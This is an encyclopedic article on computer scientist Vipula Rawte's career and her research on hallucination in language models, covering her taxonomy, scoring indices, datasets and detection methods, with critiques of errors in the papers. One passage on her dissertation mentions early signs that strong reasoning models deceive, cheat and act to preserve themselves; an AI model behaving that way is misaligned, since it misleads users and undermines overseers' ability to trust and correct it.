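# Vipula Rawte: career and research on hallucination in AI models

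## Education, early research and career

Vipula Rawte is a computer scientist who works mainly on hallucination, in which an AI model produces plausible output that is false or that its input does not support. She completed her doctorate at the AI Institute of the University of South Carolina in 2025 and is a machine learning engineer at Adobe. She began studying hallucination fairly late in her career, after building an expert system for thyroid disease, helping to write a shared vocabulary for materials scientists and working for several years on the annual reports of American companies.

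The terms "large language model" and "textual entailment" recur throughout her later work. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it write answers, summaries and stories. This training does not require the next word to be true, so a fluent answer may contain an invented date. Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. *Trust but Verify* (Rawte, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from FEVER, a public collection of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The claim that Caroline Kennedy is American is entailed by a sentence describing her as an American author, attorney and diplomat. A sentence giving only her date of birth would leave the claim open.

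Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and gives them to a model to base its answer on. The answer can still depart from the documents, and one way to catch this is to test whether the documents entail the answer. Rawte and colleagues point out that most RAG systems include no explicit check of this kind.

### Ontologies: Mumbai and the first years at Rensselaer

Rawte lists on her homepage a bachelor's degree in information technology and a master's in computer engineering, both from the University of Mumbai, with a master's thesis on the Semantic Web. The Semantic Web is a proposal to publish information online in a form that programs can process, not only for people to read. It relies on ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Programs can use an ontology to draw conclusions from facts stated in its terms.

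Her first papers date from 2015. One, with Anuradha Srinivasaraghavan, applied data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records, to health insurance fraud. The others, with Bidisha Roy of the St. Francis Institute of Technology in Mumbai, applied an ontology to medicine. One of these, *Thyroid Disease Diagnosis using Ontology based Expert System*, describes a web application in which patients enter their age, sex and symptoms. Its ontology has four main classes (age, person, symptoms and diagnosis) and links each symptom to an overactive or an underactive gland; heat intolerance, for instance, is linked to an overactive one. The application turns a patient's choices into a set of facts and a rule, and software called a reasoner draws conclusions from them. In the paper's example, Joseph is the father of James, John is Joseph's brother, and a rule states that a father's brother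 is an uncle, so the reasoner concludes that John is James's uncle. The reasoner reaches a diagnosis in the same way, from symptoms linked to a disease and a rule that assigns the disease to the patient.

They compared the ontology-based expert system with a neural network on 60 cases. The expert system correctly identified 9 of 11 overactive thyroids and 13 of 15 underactive ones, while the network identified 1 and 5. On healthy people, the two scored 32 and 31 out of 34. This is weaker evidence for ontologies than it looks, because the systems used different information as well as different methods. The network worked from the blood levels of three hormones and the expert system from symptoms. The network was also probably a poor one, since it missed ten of eleven overactive thyroids despite having the hormone levels.

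The system bases every diagnosis on listed facts and a written rule, which anyone can check. An LLM offers nothing comparable by default. In her recent papers on attribution, Rawte tries to supply some of this after the fact by linking a model's statements to the source passages that support them.

Rawte went on to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, where she first worked under Deborah McGuinness in the Tetherless World Constellation research group. She again worked on an ontology, this time for NanoMine, a shared data resource on polymer nanocomposites, which are plastics containing particles a few nanometres across. Laboratories that pool their measurements need common names for materials, processes and properties, which an ontology can provide. A paper on the ontology, written with McGuinness and five others, appeared at the ACM Web Science Conference in 2017. In the summer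 of 2018, Rawte interned at IBM Research in Zürich, where she worked on identifying the names of software products in technical reports.

### Company filings and FETILDA

Her second master's degree, in computer science, was also from Rensselaer. Mohammed Zaki advised her, and she collaborated with Aparna Gupta of the university's Lally School of Management. They studied 10-Ks, the annual reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires from publicly traded companies. A 2018 workshop paper examined how the risk factors section changes from year to year, and another in 2020 compared ways of measuring the similarity of long financial texts over time. Such comparisons are useful because much of a filing may repeat the previous one, in which case any new information is in the passages that changed.

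A 10-K was too long for BERT, the Google language model that many researchers then relied on. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the section in which management discusses the year's results usually runs to about 12,000 words. Anyone who fed that section to BERT directly had to discard most of it.

In her Rensselaer thesis, *Long contextualized document embeddings for financial reports*, Rawte (2021) tried three ways around the limit. The first used BERT to build a list of informative words, the second pooled word representations into sentence representations and those into document representations, and the third split the document into chunks. She tested them by predicting six financial ratios from company filings. TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts the words in a document and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, outperformed the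 language models built on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind BERT and today's LLMs.

The chunking method had a longer life than the other two. Xia, Rawte and colleagues (2022), in *FETILDA*, developed it into a general framework, with Bolun Xia and Rawte as equal contributors and Zaki and Gupta as co-authors. In the journal version of 2024, Xia and colleagues set out how it represents a filing:

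1. The program cuts the text into consecutive chunks, each short enough for the language model in use: 512 tokens for BERT, up to 8,192 for models with longer inputs.
2. The language model turns each chunk into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers that stands for the chunk's content.
3. A smaller network runs through the chunk vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and gives each chunk a weight. The weights add up to one.
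4. The program multiplies each chunk vector by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of chunks. That yields one vector for the whole document.
5. A last stage combines features drawn from this vector with the previous year's value of the target, such as a bank's return on assets, and outputs a forecast.

One of the tests was to forecast stock volatility, the standard deviation of a share's returns over a period. Xia and colleagues trained on filings from 1996 to 2000 and tested on filings from 2001 to 2006, scoring each method by mean squared error, where lower is better. With FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, the framework had an average error of 0.1149, compared with 0.1509 for an earlier method by Tsai and Wang that counts words from a financial sentiment dictionary. When FinBERT received only the first chunk of each document, the error was 0.1217.

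These figures are evidence of a modest benefit from using the whole document, though Xia and colleagues take them as strong evidence for doing so. With only the first 512 tokens, the model achieves about four fifths of its improvement over Tsai and Wang, and adding the remaining chunks lowers the error by about another 6%. That further gain seems to come from weighting the chunks, since a plain average of them all gave an error of 0.1211, hardly better than the first chunk alone.

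The results for banks were more mixed. Some version of FETILDA had the lowest error for six of eight financial measures on the management's discussion, and for five of eight on the shorter risk-factor sections. But the comparison included ten versions of FETILDA, which gave it more chances to have the lowest error. Xia and colleagues also examined the cases that went wrong and found that, in some short documents, the model had put nearly all the weight on a single chunk and none on others, so the forecast ignored sentences that might have mattered.

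### The AI Institute and its collaborators

Rawte did her doctorate under Amit Sheth at the AI Institute of the University of South Carolina (AIISC). The institute describes two main themes for Sheth's research group. The first, which it calls civilizing and humanizing AI, covers hallucination, bias, toxicity, misinformation and the detection of AI-generated content. The second is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit stores of knowledge, mainly knowledge graphs. These are networks of facts in which the nodes are things and the links are relations between them. They are closely related to the ontologies Rawte had built in Mumbai and Troy, so part of the institute's approach was already familiar to her.

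Most of her hallucination papers have the same senior co-authors. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research, lists nine publications on her page. Sheth and Amitava Das co-wrote five of them, and Aman Chadha co-wrote four. Sheth supervised her in his research group, which had long worked on explicit knowledge.

Das brought two decades of experience in language processing and a research programme. *This USC Professor from Kolkata is on a Journey to Civilise AI*, a profile in Analytics India Magazine, follows Das's career from a doctorate at Jadavpur University through two postdoctoral posts to the AI research laboratory Das started at the Indian company Wipro. According to the profile, Das aims to quantify the faults of language models. One index would measure how easily people can detect a model's text, another how vulnerable the model is to attack, and a third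 how much it hallucinates. A formula yet to be developed would combine them into a single "Civilising Index". The hallucination index comes from a paper at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing. The magazine calls it Das's paper, but Rawte is its first author.

Chadha's individual contribution is harder to identify. *Tutorial Proposal* (Rawte, Chadha and colleagues, 2024) lists Chadha's affiliations as Stanford University and Amazon. Chadha taught hallucination detection in the tutorials that followed.

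Das's team also worked on detecting AI-written text. *Counter Turing Test*, a paper from the team, argues that detection is harder than people think and, according to Analytics India Magazine, won an outstanding paper award at EMNLP 2023. The Anthology does not list it among Rawte's publications, and her own research remained focused on what models get wrong.

Rawte has also studied information for voters, a topic that has little to do with language models. In *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?*, Rawte, Biplav Srivastava and colleagues (2025) assembled the first dataset of frequently asked questions on voting that covers every US state, and scored the quality of the questions and answers. By their measure of quality for voters, 12% of the states were leaders and 8% were laggards.

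### The dissertation

Rawte completed her dissertation in the spring of 2025. It has six parts, and they correspond closely to papers that she wrote with the South Carolina group:

- a classification of hallucinations, with HILT, a dataset of model-written passages in which people have labelled the errors;
- the Hallucination Vulnerability Index, a score for ranking models by how prone they are to hallucinate, and an automated version of it;
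- a method of detection derived from textual entailment, with a benchmark called FACTOID;
- a way of rewording prompts and inserting pauses so that fewer hallucinations arise in the first place;
- RADIANT, a method for getting a model to make better use of the documents that a RAG system retrieves;
- an extension of the classification and the datasets to captions for images and to video generated from text.

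Rawte somewhat unexpectedly presents hallucination as a form of deception. She starts with deception among people, then turns to machines, where she distinguishes intentional deception from the unintended kind, which is hallucination. She traces hallucination to the way the systems are built, the large store of half-reliable knowledge in their parameters, and the statistical assumptions on which they run. The term "unintended deception" is a little awkward because "deception" usually implies a purpose, but it does describe the effect on readers, who end up with a false belief in either case.

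In the dissertation, Rawte mentions early signs that the strongest reasoning models deceive, cheat and act to preserve themselves, but leaves these behaviors out of scope. Rawte detects hallucinations by comparing a model's output with outside evidence. This can expose a false statement whatever its cause, but it cannot show whether the model had the correct answer available and gave another, which research on deliberate deception has to establish.

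### Teaching and the move to Adobe

Rawte began teaching conference tutorials on hallucination while she was still a doctoral student. She, Chadha, Sheth and Das prepared one on hallucination in LLMs for LREC-COLING, a joint conference on language resources and computational linguistics, in May 2024. They followed it with the *COLING 2025 Tutorial* on January 20, 2025, where Rawte taught the introduction and the session on mitigation, Chadha taught detection and Das taught the open problems. The *AAAI 2025 Tutorial*, on February 26, extended the title from language models to multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. The *LREC 2026 Tutorial*, on May 12, 2026, added hallucination in computer code. It kept the 2023 paper's distinction between a factual mirage, a hallucination in response to a factually correct prompt, and a silver lining, a hallucination in response to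 an incorrect one.

By the end of 2025 Rawte had moved into industry. *Source Attribution for Large Language Models* (Rawte, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) outlines a tutorial at a conference that December. Its biography of Rawte describes her as a machine learning engineer at Adobe Experience Cloud, Adobe's marketing and customer-data software business. Besides her internship at IBM, it mentions one at Dataminr in New York, a company that scans public data for early signs of events, and another at Adobe Research in San Jose.

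She was still at Adobe in April 2026, when the preprint of *Trust but Verify* listed her affiliation as Adobe and her three co-authors' as Adobe Research. Adobe Research lists the paper as published on October 29 at an EMNLP 2026 workshop. Nedim Lipka, one of the co-authors, also taught the December tutorial and works on attribution for Adobe's AI assistants. Since the move, Rawte has published mostly on attribution, so her current research is closely related to a problem in Adobe's own products.

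## Classifying and measuring hallucinations

Rawte's main paper on hallucination appeared at EMNLP in December 2023. Three months earlier, Rawte, Sheth and Das (2023) reviewed other researchers' work on the problem in *A Survey of Hallucination in "Large" Foundation Models*. Foundation models, which include LLMs, are large models trained on broad, unlabelled data and used for many different tasks. The survey sorts the literature into text, images, video and audio, and divides text further into general LLMs, multilingual models and models for fields such as medicine and law. A table records whether each paper detects hallucinations, whether it reduces them, and which task, dataset and metric it uses.

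This arrangement helps readers find papers but does not distinguish the kinds of error models make. The coverage is also uneven. The video section cites Liu and Wan's useful finding that 57% of model-written sentences describing videos contained factual errors. The audio section describes one project on captioning music and another on generating sound from text, neither of which was mainly about false output. Rawte and colleagues also include a short section on the benefits of hallucination in creative work, where an unexpected answer may suggest a new idea.

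### The 2023 taxonomy

*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, EMNLP 2023) classifies each hallucinated sentence by orientation, category and degree. Earlier researchers had mostly studied hallucination within a single task, such as summarization or translation. Rawte and colleagues wanted a scheme for any text that a model writes from a prompt.

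The orientation depends first on the prompt: a factual mirage follows a true one and a silver lining a false one. Each can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes four orientations in all:

- **Intrinsic factual mirage.** The model answers correctly but adds extra material. For the prompt "Capital of France", it remarks that Paris is also the world's fashion capital.
- **Extrinsic factual mirage.** The model departs from the facts. It writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the centenary of the "European Civil War", when the occasion was the centenary of the French Revolution.
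- **Intrinsic silver lining.** The model goes along with a false prompt but without a convincing story. Told that cell phone numbers are about to go public, it cites a right-to-information policy as the reason.
- **Extrinsic silver lining.** The model supplies a detailed and persuasive story. From a false announcement that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were marrying, it produced a ceremony with 50 guests and a saxophone performance.

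Earlier work on summarization used the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. There, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot confirm. By that definition, the remark about fashion would be extrinsic, since nothing in the prompt supports it. Rawte and her co-authors use the older meaning when they explain that extrinsic cases are riskier because a reader cannot check them against the prompt. Their own definitions instead depend on how far the text strays from fact or how persuasive it is, both of which are matters of degree.

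Another difficulty with the silver lining is that when a model continues a false headline with matching details, it is being faithful to its input. Some of the models in the study, such as GPT-2, did little but continue text. The output is still false, and a reader may believe it, but the model's error is partly that it didn't challenge the prompt, which takes a different skill from recalling facts.

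The second label is one of six categories. The counts below add up the paper's figures for each category across the four orientations.

| Category | What the model does | Sentences in HILT |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual voice | Attributes a quotation to someone, real or fictional, without evidence | 42,544 |
| Generated golem | Invents a person connected with a past event | 18,971 |
| Geographic erratum | Gives the wrong location for an event | 18,812 |
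| Numeric nuisance | Gives a wrong date, age, sum of money or other number | 16,245 |
| Time wrap | Mixes events from different periods | 12,170 |
| Acronym ambiguity | Expands an abbreviation wrongly | 4,310 |

In the paper's example of a time wrap, a model describes Barack Obama as the US president declining to send troops to Ukraine during the war with Russia. In the virtual voice example, a model has Pfizer's chief executive call the company's Covid-19 vaccine "a giant leap for humanity", echoing Neil Armstrong's words on the moon. In the generated golem example, a passage about an earthquake in Turkey quotes a rescuer called Hasan Cetin, but there is no evidence that he exists.

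That last sentence contains both an invented quotation and an invented person, so it would also fit the virtual voice category, but annotators had to choose one category per sentence. Rawte and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give their own example, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with the wrong war and the wrong construction date. The counts in the table therefore depend partly on which error an annotator noticed first or thought more important.

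The third label rates the degree of hallucination as mild, moderate or alarming. The main text defines a mild hallucination by its superficial impact and an alarming one by how far it strays from the topic of the prompt. The instructions to annotators instead base the degree on how much of the sentence is delusional. These criteria can lead to different ratings. One wrong digit in a drug dose is a small part of a sentence and on topic, but it could do more harm than a false report of a wedding.

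Rawte and her co-authors report that Christopher Manning, a language-processing researcher at Stanford, had expressed discontent with the word "hallucination" in an interview, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus preferred "confabulation", the psychologists' term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. They kept "hallucination", noting that it had gained wide acceptance, and focused on creating new names for its varieties. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* records a related objection from software engineers and statisticians, who think the word likens computers too closely to people. The same objection applies to "confabulation", since people do that too.

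### How the group built HILT

HILT, the dataset behind the taxonomy, contains 75,000 passages. Fifteen models each wrote 5,000 of them, half from New York Times tweets and half from false headlines in a dataset from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The group treated the tweets as factually correct. The models ranged from XLNet, with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to GPT-4.

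The group first annotated 2,000 samples itself, which allowed it to write guidelines and test an interface. It then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept only those whose labels matched its own more than 90% of the time. Four workers labelled each sentence, and a program called MACE combined their answers. The interface, as the paper describes it, showed the prompt, the full passage and the list of categories but no reference text, so workers would have had to look up for themselves whether Hasan Cetin existed.

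Agreement between annotators was fairly high. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.78 for the category of hallucination on the New York Times prompts and 0.88 on the PolitiFact prompts. For the degree, it was 0.75 and 0.62, respectively. However, Rawte and colleagues calculated these figures from a tenth of the data, labeled by three graduate students, so they are better evidence that trained people can apply the scheme than that the crowd workers applied it.

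The paper's count of 129,000 annotated hallucinated sentences includes an addition error. The six entries for intrinsic silver linings add up to 16,584, but the table gives their total as 33,168, which is double. The other three column totals are correct.

| Orientation | Sum of the six entries | Printed total |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic factual mirage | 30,225 | 30,225 |
| Extrinsic factual mirage | 40,825 | 40,825 |
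| Intrinsic silver lining | 16,584 | 33,168 |
| Extrinsic silver lining | 25,418 | 25,418 |
| All | 113,052 | 129,636 |

The entries therefore support a total of about 113,000. *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025) repeats the larger figure and subtracts it from 492,000 sentences to estimate how many in HILT are factually correct.

The contrast between true and false prompts is also more striking in the corrected figures. Both produced the same number of passages, but the true prompts led to about 71,000 labelled hallucinations and the false ones to about 42,000. This doesn't show that false prompts are safer, because the categories cover particular details, such as names, places and numbers, and a passage can accept a false premise without getting any of these wrong.

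### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

The Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI) is meant to turn these labels into one score per model, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The formula in the EMNLP paper is:

HVI = 100 / (2U) × [ Σ (N(x) − N(EFM)) × (1 − P(EFM) + δ₁) + (N(x) − N(ESL)) × (1 − P(ESL) + δ₂) ]

Its symbols have these meanings:

- U is the total number of sentences that the model wrote.
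- N(x) is the number of those sentences that contain a hallucination.
- N(EFM) and N(ESL) are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings.
- P(EFM) and P(ESL) have no definition in the paper. The natural reading is the share of all sentences that fall into each class, for instance N(EFM) divided by U. Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, define the corresponding probability for image captions in this way.
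- δ₁ and δ₂ are damping terms, which start at zero and take other values in a second round.
- Σ stands for a sum over all the sentences. Since N(x) is already a total, adding it up again would just multiply the result by U, and the example below leaves the sum out.

Suppose two models each write 100 sentences, and each model hallucinates in 40 of them. The first model produces 10 extrinsic factual mirages, 10 extrinsic silver linings, and 20 intrinsic hallucinations. The second produces 20 of each extrinsic kind and no intrinsic ones. The second should score higher on the index, because Rawte and colleagues consider extrinsic hallucinations more harmful and exclude variations among intrinsic ones as relatively minor.

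With the damping terms at zero, each half of the formula gives the first model (40 − 10) × (1 − 0.10) = 27. The two halves add up to 54, and multiplying by 100/200 gives a score of 27. For the second model, each half is (40 − 20) × (1 − 0.20) = 16, so the score is 16. The model with twice as many serious hallucinations is therefore rated less vulnerable. The ranking stays the same under any definition of P that rises with the number of extrinsic cases. If P were the share of hallucinated sentences, the scores would be 22.5 and 10.

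The damping terms might in principle correct the order, but Rawte and her co-authors do not specify them well enough to tell. The terms are "based on" μ ± rank × σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the first-round scores and the rank is the model's place among those scores. The paper does not explain when to add and when to subtract. It scales the final scores to run from 0 to 100 but does not describe any scaling of the damping terms before they enter the formula. Without such scaling, the example's mean of 21.5 would be far larger than the 0.9 or 0.8 to which the formula adds it. Because the terms use ranks, a model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. The formula does not use the severity labels.

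The ACL Anthology lists no erratum for the paper by Rawte and colleagues. The program behind the published ranking may have used a more sensible calculation than the printed formula. Readers cannot recompute any single model's score from the dataset table because it pools all 15 models.

The ranking covers only models from 2023 and earlier. Rawte and colleagues found that large models without RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training guided by people's ratings of answers) were prone to both factual mirages and silver linings. GPT-4 invented quotations much more often than GPT-3.5. Smaller models such as T5 and Dolly rarely invented people, quotations or places, though this may be partly because they wrote plainer text. The paper reaches no firm conclusion on whether size itself matters, and its size figures are unreliable. It lists GPT-4 at 170 trillion parameters, while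 the FACTOID paper, also by Rawte and colleagues, gives 1.7 trillion.

Despite these problems, Rawte and her co-authors proposed using the index to help assess compliance with the EU AI Act. The European Parliament had passed its version of the act in June 2023, and a Stanford team had graded the providers of foundation models on 12 aspects of compliance with the draft. Rawte and colleagues objected that people had to assign those grades by hand and would have to do so again whenever the models changed. They proposed HVI as the most suitable measure for two parts of such an assessment (risk and its mitigation, and machine-generated content), arguing that a program could compute it. This was premature, because the original index relied entirely on manual annotation, as Rawte and colleagues wrote two years later when they introduced an automated version, HVI_auto. A regulator who applied the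 2023 formula as printed could also have preferred the worse of two models.

### Images and video

Rawte later extended the approach to vision-language models, which take an image and produce text about it. The dataset, VHILT, has 2,000 samples from news images that the New York Times tweeted between 2011 and 2021. This time the categories came out of the data. Four student annotators marked the hallucinations they found in captions and described each one, and after 2,000 cases they settled on eight types. Rawte and colleagues assign each type a fixed degree:

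- **Alarming:** contextual guessing (unrelated elements, such as a building that is not there), identity incongruity (mistaking one person for another) and geographic erratum.
- **Mild:** visual illusion, gender anomaly and "VLM as classifier", which covers failures to tell several things apart.
- **Low:** wrong reading of text in the image and numeric discrepancy, or miscounting.

One model misidentified Sam Altman as Sean Parker on the first run and as Sergey Brin on the second. A single run may therefore be an unreliable basis for judging or ranking models.

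The new index, VHVI, drops the subtraction. It multiplies the numbers of alarming, mild and low cases by separate weights, adds the results and divides by the number of captions. Rawte and colleagues now state that, of two models with equally many hallucinations, the one with more alarming cases must score higher, a principle the 2023 formula violates. But the weights all start at one, so two models with 40 hallucinations in 100 captions would both begin at 40, regardless of severity. The later weights again come from ranks, and the formula doesn't ensure that alarming cases get the largest weight.

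The abstract mentions eight models, but the ranking covers only three: Kosmos-2 with 54, MiniGPT-v2 with 48 and Sphinx with 39. Rawte and her co-authors observe that the larger models scored lower, but the evidence is weak because there are only three models and they differ in much besides size. It is also unclear how reliable the labels are. The paper's two agreement figures for the categories, 0.7846 and 0.8499, are identical to those for the New York Times half of HILT, although the annotators, categories and task were all different. The figures were probably copied over by mistake.

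The video dataset, ViBe, covers models that generate videos from captions. The abstract on the Anthology's page *Vipula Rawte* describes 3,782 videos that ten openly available models made from 837 captions. People sorted the videos by hand into five types: vanishing subject, omission error, numeric variability, subject dysmorphia (a distorted body or object) and visual incongruity. The group then trained classifiers to recognize these types. The best had an accuracy of 0.345, compared with 0.2 for guessing among five equally common types, so the labelled videos are more useful than the classifiers.

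### Later classifications

Other researchers have cited the 2023 scheme more than they have adopted it. The survey *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes HVI as an index that takes several factors into account, and warns that HILT may suffer from annotator bias. That concern applies to the whole dataset because people labelled all of it, although the survey presents human scoring as a fallback for claims that automatic retrieval could not settle. Surveys have also mentioned factual mirage and silver lining as one classification among several, but researchers still commonly use the older terms. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, builds on the distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the input, and extrinsic hallucination, and on the distinction between factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness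 (agreement with the input).

For FACTOID, Rawte and colleagues also reduced the six categories to four, which cover numbers, times, people and places under new names. They said they had discarded a few rare categories. Of the two they dropped, acronym ambiguity was rare, but virtual voice was the most common category in HILT, with more than a third of all labelled sentences.

Newer benchmarks are often designed to identify why a model went wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, distinguish four failures: the model has stored false or outdated information, lacks the information, has the facts but reasons badly, or violates an explicit instruction. Their 9,448 test items are split into sets, each designed to isolate one failure as far as possible. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark, covers the first three by their account but evaluates only the finished output, which makes the cause hard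 to locate.

The 2023 taxonomy has the same limitation. A claim that Obama was president during the war in Ukraine counts as a time wrap whether the model's information was out of date, missing or badly applied. These causes call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Wu and colleagues tried three common strategies (worked examples in the prompt, training on instructions and training on reasoning), and none brought stable improvements across all four failures.

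PRISM's overall score is also simpler than HVI. It is the average of four hallucination rates, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score of 24 models, at 13.9%. But PRISM counts an answer that exceeds a length limit as a hallucination, which extends the term well beyond false content. Rawte's categories are closer to what a reader would want to check in a news story: who spoke, where, when and how many. Wu and colleagues list eight earlier benchmarks for comparison but do not include HILT.

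## Detecting, avoiding and correcting hallucinations

Between 2023 and 2025, Rawte worked on rewording prompts before a model answers them, checking the answers for hallucinations, and then correcting the text or retraining the model. She also co-wrote a 2024 survey of mitigation techniques with S.M Towhidul Islam Tonmoy, who took part in most of the projects below.

### Rewording the prompt

In *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting*, Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2024) propose rephrasing prompts for language models, as a speaker usually does for a listener who has missed part of a sentence. They suspect that a model fills gaps with invented details when it has not properly processed the prompt, so a clearer prompt should reduce hallucinations.

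The group had 21 models write passages from New York Times tweets to see how the readability, formality and concreteness of prompts affect hallucination. Readability depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. Concreteness is the average rating of the words on a scale where "justice" scores 1 and "apple" 5. The advice on concreteness is hard to follow, because prompts scoring 2.2 to 3.3 worked best and models handled higher scores badly, yet the paper also recommends raising concreteness to prevent errors about people and places.

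The method does not rewrite prompts to reach a target on any of these scales. It works as follows:

1. GPT-3 writes up to five paraphrases. The program drops those that barely differ from the original and those that an entailment model does not accept as following from it.
2. For each version, the program estimates how much every word influences the model's output. It uses integrated gradients, a standard technique for this, and averages the results of three variants.
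3. It picks the version whose word scores are closest to the average of all the versions and whose topics best match the original. The two criteria have equal weight, and the original prompt can win.
4. It inserts pause tokens after conjunctions. These carry no meaning but give the model extra steps of processing before it has to produce output. Formality and concreteness matter here, since formal, concrete text gets two pauses and text that scores low gets ten.
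5. The group trains a small model to handle the pauses and transfers the result to the large one, changing only its last layer. It calls this reverse proxy tuning.

In the paper's example, the prompt asks which individuals "possessed" the ships associated with the Boston Tea Party, and the selected paraphrase asks who the owners were. The paraphrase scores higher than the original on readability (58 versus 29) but lower on concreteness. The selection step is also questionable. It is meant to find the version that the model processes most fully, but closeness to the average doesn't establish that, and the average of several poorly processed versions is still poor.

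To measure the effect, the group compared the models' answers with sentences from a web search, using an entailment model. These are the average support scores, where higher is better:

| Type of detail | Original prompt | Best paraphrase | Paraphrase, pauses and reverse proxy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Places | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Numbers | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
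| Times | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Averaged over the four types, support rises from about 0.42 to 0.51 with the paraphrase alone and to 0.75 with the full method, so most of the gain comes from the last two steps. But Rawte and colleagues did not test the same training without the pauses, so it is unclear whether the pauses help. The scores are also odd, because an entailment model normally divides a total of 1 among support, refutation and neither, but the original prompts for people score 0.63, 0.54 and 0.78. The researchers may have taken the highest score over several sentences, but they do not explain the figures.

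The method also needs a model whose internals the user can inspect and retrain, so people who can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface cannot use it. The paper lists GPT-4 among its 21 models but does not explain how the group obtained integrated gradients for it. Rawte and her co-authors acknowledge that they had no time to try simpler approaches, such as putting examples of pauses in the prompt, which some of the team thought might work about as well.

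### Factual entailment

The evaluation above relies on ordinary textual entailment. In *FACtual enTailment fOr hallucInation Detection*, Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary entailment models miss many hallucinations. Their example is again the claim that President Obama declined to send troops to Ukraine. A search finds a White House transcript in which Joe Biden says that the United States will not send troops there, but an ordinary entailment model does not classify the claim as refuted.

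Strictly speaking, the model may be right, because a statement by Biden does not rule out the same statement by Obama. Readers spot the error because they know who was president at the time, so what the group calls factual entailment requires background knowledge as well as a comparison of two texts. The group was more optimistic in 2023, when Rawte and colleagues wrote that entailment could distinguish sentences about Obama from sentences about Biden and had trouble only with more similar names, such as AI and AAAI.

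The proposed detector makes three predictions together:

- **Relation.** The source supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
- **Type of hallucination.** For the Obama claim, the detector gives a probability of 0.74 to an error of time and divides the rest among people, places and numbers.
- **Span.** It marks the words that conflict, here "Barack Obama" in the claim and "Joe Biden" in the source. It does this only when the source refutes the claim.

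This is multi-task learning, in which one system trains on several related tasks so that learning one can help with the others. The published version uses Jina, a model that turns long texts into vectors, together with Llama 3 and two smaller language models. The span is probably the most useful output in practice, because it shows an editor which words to check.

### How the group made FACTOID

Training such a detector takes many pairs of sentences with known relations. The group made FACTOID from HILT by changing a detail in a sentence and paraphrasing the result, with a different procedure for each type:

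- **Numbers.** A program changes them at random, by up to 20% according to the paper. In the printed example, though, a cut of 8% in Twitter's workforce becomes 10%, 4% or 2%, all of which are outside that range.
- **Times.** A language model answers questions about dates and office-holders, and two students use the answers to move people into the wrong period. A sentence about the Obama administration and the Amber Alert programme, which began in 1996, becomes one about the Jefferson administration.
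- **People.** The program substitutes a name that is close to the original in a vector representation of words.
- **Places.** It substitutes a distant one, so that a plane crash in Nevada moves to Tokyo, Oslo or Melbourne.

The result has about 1.94 million supporting pairs and 230,000 contradicting ones. A human reviewer rejected 20% of the pairs checked, including paraphrases that did not contradict the original.

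Some of the remaining pairs have the same problem. One original sentence quotes Hasan Cetin, the invented earthquake rescuer from HILT, and the altered versions quote rescuers with other names. Several rescuers can speak after an earthquake, so the original and altered sentences are compatible, and both are false. A detector trained on such pairs learns to detect changed names, which is useful when the source is reliable but differs from recognizing falsehoods.

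The comparison of paraphrasing programs also contains an error. The preprint compared Pegasus, T5 and GPT-3. The published version lists Llama 3, Pegasus and GPT-4 but prints the same nine figures in the same order, so Pegasus now has the scores previously given to T5. At least one of the tables must be mislabelled.

### How well the detector works

Rawte and colleagues published the final version in May 2025 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. It reports these scores:

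| Type of hallucination | Ordinary entailment | Factual entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Places | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Numbers | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Times | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.665 |

The published paper reports a 40% improvement in accuracy. The preprint gives 40% in its abstract but 30% in its list of contributions, and Rawte later used 30% in a summary of her doctoral research. None of these sources explains the difference, and neither figure matches the table, where the average more than doubles, rising by 34.5 percentage points. The paper's discussion of its limitations also gives 66% for time errors, while the table gives 0.59.

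It is also unclear what the scores measure. Nearly 90% of the pairs in FACTOID are supporting, so a program that always answered "support" would have an accuracy of about 0.89. The figures in the table are more likely to be the share of hallucinations that each method caught. If so, factual entailment is a large improvement but still misses about a third of them, and the table doesn't include a false alarm rate.

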